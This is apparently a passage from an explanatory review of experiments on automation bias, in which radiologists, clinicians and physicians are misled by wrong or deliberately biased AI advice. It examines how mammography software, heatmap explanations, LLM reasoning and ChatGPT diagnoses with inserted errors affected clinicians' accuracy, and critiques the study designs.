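Differences between the mammograms may also have contributed to the fall. The trial's abstract describes a single set of 40 mammograms, with false categories on 12. It does not report how the researchers chose the 12, how many steps the false categories were from the true ones, or whether anyone saw the same mammograms with correct suggestions. If every reader saw false categories on the same 12, and those were harder than the other 28, the fall overstates the effect of the advice. The size of the errors matters because a category one step from the truth is easier to believe than one three steps away. Readers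 disagreed with the reference category about a fifth of the time even when they were shown it, so the correct category was evidently debatable for many of these mammograms.

### Earlier mammography software

A study of older software shows how much the results can differ between cases. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied R2 ImageChecker, which marked areas of a mammogram that might contain an abnormality but did not classify them. In an earlier British trial, 50 readers had each examined 180 cases with and without the program, which made no significant difference to their average accuracy. Alberdi and colleagues wanted to know what readers did when the program failed, but the trial contained too few failures to answer that question.

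Alberdi and colleagues assembled 60 new cases from the manufacturer's collection, 30 of them cancers. The program's errors were natural, but the researchers selected cases so that it missed two-thirds of the cancers (20 of 30), compared with about a third in the earlier trial. They disguised the change by keeping the number of correctly marked cancers close to what readers had seen before. All 20 readers had taken part in the earlier trial and knew the program as sensitive, so that experience served the same purpose as the ten correct suggestions in the Dratsch trial.

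These readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer for further tests. Alberdi and colleagues had not planned a comparison group that would work without the program, so they couldn't tell whether the program had misled the readers or the cancers were hard to see. They therefore ran a second study, in which 19 other readers examined the same cases without the program and recalled 68% of the women with cancer.

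| Type of case | Correct decisions with program | Correct decisions without program | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% | −9 |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% | −13 |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% | −25 |
| Normal, with marks | 92% | 87% | +5 |
| Normal, no marks | 94% | 88% | +6 |

In the first study, accuracy was 81% on cancers the program marked correctly and 21% on those it left unmarked. This 60-point drop matches the one among Dratsch and colleagues' inexperienced readers. But accuracy also dropped by 44 points, from 90% to 46%, among readers who saw the same cancers without the program. Nearly three-quarters of the apparent effect of the missing marks therefore came from the difficulty of the unmarked cancers. The mammogram trial might have less of this problem, because experimenters who invent the errors can put them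 on cases of ordinary difficulty.

Readers with the program did worse on every kind of cancer and better on every kind of normal case, so they were more reluctant to recall anyone. The program may have caused this, or the two groups may have already differed, since Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers at random. Readers with the program scored 9 points lower on correctly marked cancers and 25 points lower on unmarked ones. If the 9-point gap reflects a difference between the groups, the missing marks could explain about 16 of the 25 points. The groups' qualifications offer no obvious explanation, because 12 of the 20 readers with the program were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. Undetectable cancers don't explain the result either. After six experienced readers reviewed the images, Alberdi and colleagues set aside six cancers that were probably invisible on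 a mammogram. Readers with the program still scored 33% on the remaining unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing mark could lead a reader to miss a cancer. The reader may search an unmarked mammogram less thoroughly, or may notice something doubtful, see that the program hasn't marked it, and decide it is harmless. The program put an average of about two marks on each case, most of them false alarms, so a case with no marks could seem informative. Some readers evidently did not notice how often the program was failing. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five thought the program's marks were more useful than in the earlier trial because fewer of them were distracting.

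Zheng and colleagues (2001), in *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*, had included an unassisted condition. Seven radiologists read 120 cases in five display modes, one of which had no marks. In the other four, software marked either 90% or 50% of the true abnormalities, with an average of either 0.5 or 2 false alarms per image. This was a degraded tool in the strict sense, and varying the two rates independently let the researchers separate the effects of missed abnormalities and false alarms.

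The best version (90% detection and few false alarms) improved the radiologists' performance over reading without marks, and performance declined as the marks became less accurate. False alarms mattered more for masses, while the detection rate mattered more for clusters of microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium). The reason may be that specks are easy to overlook and masses are hard to interpret, but the experiment did not test this. With less accurate marks, the radiologists also missed more abnormalities in areas the software had left unmarked. Zheng and colleagues' design can identify the level of quality at which software stops being useful, which neither the Dratsch trial nor Alberdi and colleagues' first study could do. However, it compares whole display modes, so it is less informative about how a radiologist responds to a particular mark.

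The British trial's null result also hid opposite effects. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed its data by the difficulty of each cancer and the skill of each reader. For the 44 less discriminating readers, the program raised the detection of 45 relatively easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six most discriminating readers, it lowered the detection of 15 relatively difficult cancers by 14.5 percentage points. The researchers chose these groupings after looking at the data, and six readers is a small group, so the second figure is more a reason for further study than a reliable estimate. The effect is plausible, though, because it is mostly the best readers who would detect difficult cancers without the program, and it can only cause a miss when the reader would otherwise have been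 right.

### Recent imaging experiments

Newer imaging experiments have tended to use the errors of real AI systems and to include unassisted readings. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* described one such study in July 2026. Ten readers interpreted 60 screening cases without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial tool. The cases included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. Median sensitivity on these, the share of cancers that a reader identified, was 71% without the tool and 39% with it. The readers and the cancers were the same both times, so the 32-point loss is a much cleaner estimate of H than the falls in the Dratsch trial. Everyone read without AI first, so order may have had some effect, but remembering the cases should have improved the second reading.

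Cameras also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the tool missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without, and each pause lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These differences are statistically significant but small compared with the drop in the readers' sensitivity, which fell by almost half. Their small size gives some support to Alberdi and colleagues' idea that readers sometimes see an abnormality and then dismiss it, although averages over a whole reading could hide a larger change in how readers looked at the area containing the cancer.

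In this study, readers correctly dismissed 21% of 14 normal cases without AI and 39% with it, even though the tool had wrongly marked all 14. In one case, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when reading alone, but only two did when the tool showed three marks with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. The low scores may have reassured them, although the researchers classed any visible mark on a normal case as an error. Radiologists in the Dratsch trial saw a definite category, which is harder to interpret as reassurance.

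False alarms did mislead some readers of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 scans with and without AI. The false findings illustrated in the paper are harmless variations in blood vessels that resemble aneurysms, a mistake a real detector would make. Inexperienced readers rated scans with false findings "unremarkable" 63.3% of the time without AI and 23.3% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. This is better evidence than the Dratsch trial that experience protects people, because it separates the harm of AI advice from the benefit. But each group gave only 30 ratings in each condition, so the lack of effect among the very experienced readers could easily be chance.

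### Answers before and after the advice

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 40 qualified radiographers, who take X-rays, and 54 students. Each participant assessed three examinations of the arm or hand from a pool of 21. For each image, they judged whether it showed an abnormality, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI and judged again. After the last image in each examination, they saw the AI's diagnosis with a percentage confidence and gave a final answer.

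Rainey and colleagues used errors made by a neural network they had trained. The network performed well on laboratory test images but poorly on X-rays from an Australian hospital. The researchers picked the 21 examinations at random from a set of 268, and the network was right on 12 of the 21.

| Network's diagnosis | Accuracy before AI | After heatmap | After diagnosis | Overall change (points) |
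|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% | +13.4 |
| Wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% | −4.8 |

Participants' first answers were more accurate on the examinations that the network got wrong, the opposite of what Alberdi and colleagues found. The final answers alone would show 62.6% accuracy with right advice and 57.5% with wrong advice, a gap of about 5 points, but the changes from the first answers add up to 18 points. A missing baseline can therefore hide an effect of advice as well as exaggerate one, so the true effect in the Dratsch trial could in principle be larger than the observed fall.

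Students lost more accuracy with wrong advice (9.6 points) than radiographers did (4.3 points), while both groups gained 13 to 15 points with right advice. Only the improvement with right advice was statistically significant, and some counts in the paper's results table do not add up across the two groups, so the figures for harm are rough. Participants used whatever screen they had, and 43% used a mobile phone, which probably lowered their accuracy throughout.

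A more basic difficulty is that participants gave their first answer after seeing one image and their last after seeing the whole examination, so some of the improvement may have come from the additional views. If those views alone raised accuracy by 5 points, the benefit of right advice would be about 8 points instead of 13, and the harm of wrong advice about 10 instead of 5. Rainey and colleagues also asked for a judgment after participants had seen all the images but before the AI's diagnosis appeared, but they left those answers out of the analysis. Comparing them with the final answers would have isolated the effect of the diagnosis.

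People may improve on a second look even when the evidence stays the same. A control group that answers twice with no advice in between would measure this. Holding the sessions with and without advice weeks apart avoids the immediate second look but adds random variation. In the British trial, readers changed their recall decision on the same case about 28% of the time between the sessions with and without the program, and experts often change their minds about doubtful cases for no external reason. Having people answer before and after seeing the advice can tie a change of mind more closely to the advice, which is useful when each person sees only a few wrong suggestions.

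One safeguard Dratsch proposed was to show radiologists how confident the AI is. In Rainey and colleagues' material, however, the network classified one examination with a real abnormality as having none, with 99.3% confidence.

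## Hospital clinicians shown a systematically biased model

Another proposed safeguard is to show doctors what the AI based its answer on. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Sarah Jabbour, a computer scientist at the university, and her colleagues tested this idea in a trial published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. They built deliberately biased models and showed half the participants images that could reveal the bias.

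The participants were 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 US states. They read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot supply the blood with enough oxygen. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting obstruction of the airways. A patient can have several of these or none, so clinicians judged each of the three separately in every vignette, using the patient's symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray.

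The trial had nine vignettes. According to The Hospitalist, clinicians saw two without AI, then six with AI, then one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The ninth is not part of the AI comparisons. The trial's registry record, the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists those as no model, a standard model and a biased model, the last two with and without explanations. Three of the six AI vignettes came with the standard model's predictions and three with a biased model's. Clinicians saw a score from 0 to 100 for each diagnosis and did not know which kind of model had produced it.

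### A bias that follows a rule

The researchers made three biased models and showed each clinician only one of them. The first always gave a high pneumonia score to patients aged 80 or over. The second always gave a high heart-failure score to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. The third always gave a high COPD score when the X-ray had been through a particular image filter. The standard model supplied the scores for the other two diagnoses. The pneumonia model had learned to predict age, but the researchers presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia.

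The first model could give an 82-year-old a false pneumonia score at every admission, and the same software would repeat the mistake at a second hospital. But unlike random errors, these followed a rule that an attentive clinician could discover.

The explanations gave clinicians a faster way to make the same discovery. They were heatmaps laid over the X-ray, highlighting the areas that had most influenced the score. On one X-ray of a patient with pneumonia, the standard model's heatmap highlighted part of the lung. The age-based model's heatmaps highlighted bone, which becomes less dense with age but has nothing to do with pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team considered these explanations obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model when they saw them.

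Clinicians would have found it harder to work out the rule without a heatmap, because each saw only three vignettes from the biased model and a high pneumonia score for an old patient is not surprising in itself. Many were also not looking for a bias, since 66.7% of participants were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

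### Worse than no advice

| Predictions shown | Accuracy | Change from no AI (points) | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Clinicians were 14.2 points less accurate with the biased model than with the standard one. Because they assessed the first two vignettes without AI, the researchers could tell that about four-fifths of this gap was harm, with the biased model making clinicians less accurate than they were on their own. If the standard model's benefit and the biased model's harm stayed constant, a model that was biased for about one patient in five would leave average accuracy the same as with no AI, though all of the harm would fall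 on that group.

The loss came mainly from lower specificity, the share of absent conditions that clinicians correctly ruled out. This was expected, because all three rules made the model report a disease too often. Real models can also be biased toward missing a disease, which the trial did not test. Jenna Wiens, one of the trial's senior researchers, gives the example of a model that scores women too low for heart failure because it learned from records in which doctors had underdiagnosed them. The trial's heatmaps would have been little help against such a bias, since they appeared only when a score was above 50.

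The 11.3-point drop may also understate how strongly clinicians followed the biased score. The registered definition of accuracy counts all three judgments per vignette, but the bias affected only one of them. If the researchers scored the biased vignettes this way, and accuracy on the other two judgments stayed at baseline, accuracy on the affected diagnosis fell by about 34 points.

### How solid the baseline is

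Two vignettes give only six judgments per clinician, too few to estimate any individual's skill, but the total of up to about 2,700 across all clinicians is enough to establish that the biased model lowered average accuracy. A bigger concern is that clinicians always saw the unassisted vignettes first, so practice could have improved their later answers and hidden some of the harm, or tiredness could have exaggerated it.

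The order of the vignettes is unlikely to explain the main result, because the standard model's vignettes were in the same later block of six and accuracy rose on those. If answering later lowered clinicians' accuracy by 3 points, the true benefit of the standard model would be 5.9 points and the true harm of the biased model 8.3. Order could account for all of the harm only if answering later lowered accuracy by more than 11 points, which seems implausible in a survey of nine cases. Mixing the unassisted vignettes in with the others would have removed the doubt about order.

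The standard model also made mistakes. The university calls it only "reasonably accurate", so the 2.9-point gain combines the effects of its correct and incorrect advice, and the benefit of correct advice alone was presumably larger. The standard model also supplied two of the three scores in each biased vignette, so its natural errors, rather than the planted bias, could have caused some of the loss there.

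### Real mistakes, and hiding them

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues ran a follow-up, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), using only errors the model made on its own, with none planted. They gave 259 clinicians three vignettes without AI and then six with it, and compared treatment decisions for the conditions the model got wrong. Clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the wrong predictions. With the wrong predictions, they gave more unnecessary treatments (55% against 40% without AI) and withheld more necessary ones (41% against 31%).

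The follow-up also tested a different remedy, hiding predictions likely to do harm. For about half the clinicians, the software replaced every wrong prediction with a message that the model "defers to you". Researchers usually evaluate this approach by simulation, assuming that people who see no prediction will decide as they would have without AI. Accuracy recovered somewhat, to 55%, and unnecessary treatment returned almost to its unassisted rate, at 41%. But clinicians still withheld 42% of necessary treatments, significantly more than without AI.

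The clinicians may have taken the missing score as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, much as a mammogram without computer marks can look reassuring. The researchers had tried to prevent this by making participants tick a box to confirm that the hidden prediction could be positive or negative. The remedy also had an unrealistic advantage, because Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, while a hospital system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong.

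### Did the explanations fail?

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial cannot rule out a substantial benefit, because the upper end of the interval is nearly two-thirds of the harm that the biased model did. But heatmaps did not eliminate that harm, since clinicians who saw them still did significantly worse than with no AI.

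The width of the interval implies a standard error of about 2.5 points, which gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a true benefit of about 7 points. Detecting a benefit of 2.3 points with the same probability would take more than nine times as many clinicians. The University of Michigan's registry record lists partial recovery as the hypothesis, and these results neither confirm nor refute it. The record first appeared in October 2023, more than eight months after the study ended, so it isn't evidence that the researchers chose this hypothesis beforehand.

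The results with the standard model are further evidence that the heatmaps did not expose the bias. Clinicians who saw heatmaps were more accurate than those who didn't, by 1.5 percentage points with the standard model and 2.3 with the biased one. If the heatmaps had exposed the bias, they should have helped much more with the biased model. The similar differences could mean that heatmaps help slightly with any model, or that the group who saw them happened to be slightly better at diagnosis.

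Heatmaps can also add little when the AI is useful. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when the researchers added images showing what had influenced those predictions. The second increase was not significant.

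A heatmap shows where a model found its evidence, but the clinician still has to work out why that area mattered, and a strange result on one X-ray could be a one-off error. Developers are better placed than a busy doctor at the bedside to find a bias because they can examine many cases together. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends explanations that cover the whole model, which would show, for instance, whether age had a disproportionate influence on its predictions. In an example from *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, a closer look at a model that predicted deaths in intensive care revealed that a visit from a priest was one of its strong predictors.

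### Faulty explanations for sound advice

The heatmaps in the Michigan trial accurately explained a bad model. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) instead attached false explanations to a working model's advice in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. Their system recommended insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and listed the factors behind each dose, such as earlier blood sugar readings.

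Eight clinicians chose doses for the same 40 cases in three stages, at least a week apart. They worked first without AI, then with the AI's recommended dose, then with that dose and its explanation. Their average distance from the dose chosen by an expert panel fell from 1.14 units without AI to 1.01 with the dose alone and 0.89 with the explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not significant, and the clinicians were by then seeing the cases for the third time.

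For ten cases, He and colleagues kept the AI's doses but gave faulty explanations for them, without telling the clinicians. They randomly shuffled the factors and their supposed effects, and experts checked that none of the resulting combinations was medically plausible. The benefit of the AI's help shrank and in some cases reversed, especially among clinicians with only one to three years of experience. Since the doses came from the same model, this suggests that clinicians paid attention to the content of the explanations and were not simply reassured by having one.

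It is less clear that the faulty explanations led to worse doses. The researchers measured benefit with a score that combines the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. A clinician who noticed that an explanation made no sense, and became less sure of a correct dose, could therefore be scored as harmed. But doubt is a reasonable response to such an explanation, and Jabbour's team had hoped their heatmaps would provoke it. Reporting accuracy and confidence separately would show whether the planted explanations misled clinicians or alerted them to a problem. With eight clinicians and ten cases, the experiment is also too small to give more than a rough estimate of the effect's size.

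### Written reasoning from language models

Language models can explain their reasons in words, which may be easier to check than a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's own errors in place.

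Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI. The gains from the bare diagnosis (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) were not significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures on how often radiologists followed its advice give little support for this:

| GPT-4's output | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
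|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges cover cases where GPT-4's explanation was right and cases where it was wrong. Radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis about as often with the reasoning as with the bare diagnosis. The reasoning looks better for catching errors only when compared with the list. It seems to have made radiologists more willing to accept right answers, and GPT-4 also gave more right answers when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75% for the bare diagnosis). When the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. That check is weak evidence about errors, because all three assisted groups scored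 about 90% or higher on those cases, which suggests that GPT-4 was right on most of them.

The results for wrong advice also rest on few cases. GPT-4 was wrong on four of the 20 cases when it gave its reasoning, five when it gave a bare diagnosis and seven when it gave a list, and these were not all the same cases. By planting errors, the researchers could have attached the same wrong diagnosis to the same scan in all three formats. Some radiologists would also have reached the same wrong diagnosis without GPT-4's advice.

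Doctors still followed wrong lists at a high rate. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list look complete, so doctors stop considering anything outside it. Clinicians in the Michigan study also saw scores for a fixed set of diagnoses, but that set covered everything they had to judge.

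## Physicians given ChatGPT diagnoses with inserted errors

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, deliberately put errors into a language model's diagnoses, whereas Spitzer and colleagues could study only the mistakes that GPT-4 happened to make. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using language models, including how to evaluate the models' answers critically. The trial ran from June to August 2025 and later appeared in the journal NEJM AI.

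Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, in person or over a video call. They could consult conventional reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received recommendations with errors inserted for three of the six vignettes. The other half received ChatGPT's unmodified recommendations for the same vignettes, though these may have contained some mistakes of ChatGPT's own. Opening the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

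The recommendations were differential diagnoses, which list the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry record, describes the inserted mistakes as "subtle yet clinically significant errors" that trained doctors should be able to identify. Such errors are hard to design, because one that no ordinary doctor could spot would test knowledge more than vigilance, and an obvious one would mislead almost nobody. The record gives no examples, so readers can't judge how well the errors fit that description.

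### How the scoring affects the result

For each vignette, participants named three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the single diagnosis they thought most likely, and up to three next steps. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. Each plausible diagnosis, correct finding and fully correct next step earned 1 point. The top diagnosis earned 18 points if it was the most accurate answer, 9 if it was reasonable and none if it was wrong.

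The top diagnosis made up 60% of the maximum score of 30 points, assuming the scorers graded one supporting and one opposing response for each diagnosis. An earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the top diagnosis at most 2 points, or about 9% of the total on the same assumption. The heavier weighting was public while the trial was still recruiting, so the researchers did not choose it after seeing the final results. It is also defensible, because the top diagnosis largely determines how a doctor treats a patient.

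| Outcome | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 |

The top diagnosis is worth 60% of the score, so its 18.3-point fall accounts for about 11 of the 14 points in the first row, and the two rows are largely the same finding. Scores on the rest of the rubric must have fallen by about 7.5 points to account for the other 3. Under the weights in the April registration, the same answers would have produced an overall gap of perhaps 8 or 9 points.

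The raw differences, 11.6 and 14.4 points, are smaller than the adjusted ones. With only 22 physicians in each group, the groups probably differed somewhat by chance, and adjustment can correct for part of that imbalance. The trial's preprint gives a 95% confidence interval of −19.7 to −8.3 for the main result.

That interval probably doesn't reflect how much the result depends on which errors the researchers chose. They tested three flawed cases, and different errors might have misled many more or far fewer physicians.

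### From 14 points to 28

The 14-point gap is an average over six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the gap averaged about 28 points on the flawed cases. For the top diagnosis, it would be about 37 points, leaving physicians with roughly 54% of the available marks on those cases. Many physicians evidently resisted the wrong advice or never read it.

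Physicians who didn't open the recommendations couldn't be misled by them, so if the same 70% would have opened them in either group, a 28-point gap across all physicians amounts to about 40 points among those who did. The 40-point figure better describes how doctors respond to wrong advice they have seen, but the 28-point figure is a better guide to what happens when a hospital makes such a tool available.

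Both figures assume that the errors did not affect scores on the three sound cases, but they may have. Physicians who caught an error might have trusted ChatGPT's correct advice less afterward. If this lowered scores on the sound cases by 4 points, the gap on the flawed cases would be 24 points instead of 28. Catching an error might also have made physicians more careful with every case, and the gap on the flawed cases would then be larger than 28 points. Checking this would require separate averages for the sound and flawed cases. Outside researchers probably cannot calculate them, because the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025) lists the individual data as not available for sharing.

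### The missing group without ChatGPT

The trial compared flawed recommendations with sound ones, so the 28-point difference is the benefit of right advice plus the harm of wrong advice (B + H). No group worked without AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have on their own.

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, another copy of the registry record, confirms that the comparison group also had ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the cases behind the average drop of 14 points in accuracy came with sound advice. A 2026 seminar announcement for Qazi's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* gets both points wrong by saying that a confident but incorrect diagnosis from a language model lowers accuracy by 14 points "relative to unassisted physicians". The preprint's abstract describes the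 comparison correctly.

The mistake matters because plausible guesses about the missing group lead to opposite conclusions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through vignettes with or without GPT-4. Access raised scores by 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8. The Pakistani group also ran a trial with an unassisted arm. In *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, Akhtar (2025) registered a comparison of doctors trained to use language models, half working with ChatGPT-4o and half with standard resources only. Qazi's announcement reports a gain of 27.5 points in what is probably this trial, but credits it to training in AI literacy.

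Suppose that each of these gains, in turn, was the benefit of sound advice in the trial with planted errors:

| Source of the assumed benefit | B | H | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 2 | 26 | 93% |
| The Pakistani group's other trial | 27.5 | 0.5 | 2% |

In the first case, flawed advice is much worse than none, and ChatGPT is worth consulting only if it is right more than nine times in ten. In the second, physicians with flawed advice do about as well as those with no advice, and the 28-point gap is almost entirely help they didn't get. Neither figure can be safely applied to this trial, because the trials differed in their cases, participants and possibly their scoring, and physicians in the other two could question the model themselves. The second figure at least comes from doctors with similar training in the same country, which is some reason to think that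 B was substantial. A third group of 22 physicians without ChatGPT would have been far better evidence than either figure.

The trial also had no group of untrained physicians, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out. It therefore shows that a 20-hour course did not make physicians immune to wrong advice, but not whether the course reduced the damage or by how much.

### Is it automation bias or just bad information?

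Qazi and colleagues interpret their result as automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, so the result may have nothing to do with automation. A physician who reads a plausible argument for the wrong diagnosis in a colleague's notes may also be misled. The trial did not compare errors from ChatGPT with the same errors from a colleague, so it does not directly test this objection.

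An earlier experiment compared advice attributed to an AI with advice attributed to a radiologist. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 265 physicians in the United States and Canada, 138 of them radiologists and 127 in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short history, a set of findings and a proposed diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half the participants were told it came from an AI model called CHEST-AI and half that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. Both were described as having a record on par with experts in the field. Each physician received six correct diagnoses and two wrong ones, which came with findings that supported them. The researchers randomly varied which cases had the wrong diagnoses.

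Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points among radiologists and 38 among other physicians, compared with right advice, and the label made no significant difference. About 28% of the radiologists accepted both wrong diagnoses and a similar share rejected both. Among the other physicians, 42% accepted both and 17% rejected both. These shares imply that radiologists accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses and the others about 62%. Combined with the gaps in accuracy, they also imply that radiologists accepted about 90% of the right diagnoses and the others about 75%, so radiologists were much better at telling right advice from wrong.

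The study counted a physician as accurate for rejecting a wrong diagnosis, even if the alternative they proposed was also wrong. The experiment therefore mainly measures whether physicians accepted the diagnoses they were shown. That suits the comparison between the labels but gives little indication of how many patients would have received a correct diagnosis. Gaube and colleagues had no unassisted arm either.

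The experiment supports Zwaan and colleagues, but it doesn't show that the source of the advice has no effect. Each physician saw only two wrong diagnoses, so the radiologists gave about 138 answers to wrong advice under each label and the other physicians about 127. With so few answers, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of ten points between the labels in either group.

The stated source of advice can also matter when the advice is correct. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians received only correct advice, attributed to an AI or a human radiologist, with or without marks on the image. They were most accurate when the advice was attributed to an AI and the image was marked. Because none of the advice was wrong, the experiment could not show whether this combination would also make wrong advice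 more misleading.

#### What Qazi and colleagues could reply

Part of the dispute is about definitions. The registry record, like the review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, defines automation bias as over-reliance, which doesn't require people to trust a machine more than a person. By that definition, the trial found automation bias if physicians gave flawed recommendations more weight than they deserved. But the definition doesn't specify why they did so. If physicians tend to accept plausible advice from any source, a remedy aimed at a special trust in machines could fail.

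An AI system can do more damage than a colleague even if doctors are equally likely to believe either. Gaube and colleagues note that doctors usually review a case themselves before asking a colleague, while software may show its answer before they have formed a view. Doctors can also question a colleague, who may express doubt. The fictional Dr. Johnson offered neither advantage, because the advice appeared with the X-ray as fixed text. Changing only the adviser's name was the right way to isolate the effect of the label, but it made the human adviser behave like software, so a real colleague's advice could be less misleading than Dr. Johnson's. Doctors can also consult a chatbot about many more patients than they would discuss with a colleague, so the same rate of acceptance could lead to more mistakes.

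Radiologists' ratings of the advice also support the reply. The radiologists rated it about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they believed it came from an AI, but the label did not measurably change how often they followed it. Doctors who say they are sceptical of AI may therefore be no less likely to follow its wrong advice.

Zwaan and colleagues' objection is valid against the claim that the physicians were misled because the advice came from a machine, but it doesn't undermine the finding that trained physicians with other references available followed some of ChatGPT's errors. Giving another group the same flawed recommendations under a senior physician's name would test whether the machine label mattered. Even if it didn't, the timing and volume of AI advice could still make it more dangerous in practice.

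Gaube and colleagues also proposed that showing AI advice only on request might reduce over-reliance. In Qazi and colleagues' experiment, physicians chose whether to open the recommendations, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. But the experiment had no group that saw the advice automatically, so we can't tell whether having the choice helped.

### Accuracy ratings and traffic lights

A second trial used deliberate errors to test a remedy for automation bias. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six vignettes and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the vignettes contained errors, and this time both groups saw the same ones. One group also saw two cues about how far to trust the advice.

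The first cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which reminded physicians that it makes mistakes. The second was a rating of the specific recommendation, shown as a number and a red, orange or green light. According to the trial's registry record on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the researchers planned to calculate this rating by prompting three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) for their confidence ratings in the recommendation and averaging the results. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green at 100%, and orange in between.

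Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher on average (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups had the same flawed advice, so this difference measures the effect of the cues without the need for an unassisted group. But the interval is wide and includes benefits of less than 2 points, which would be too small to matter much.

Of the two cues, the general accuracy figure could make physicians more reluctant to accept any advice, right or wrong, while the light that changes from case to case could help them tell right advice from wrong, which would lower the tool's break-even accuracy. Qazi and colleagues tested the cues only together, so the 7.6 points could come from either. Testing each cue in a separate group would show which is worth adding to hospital software.

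#### Did the cues make physicians reject good advice?

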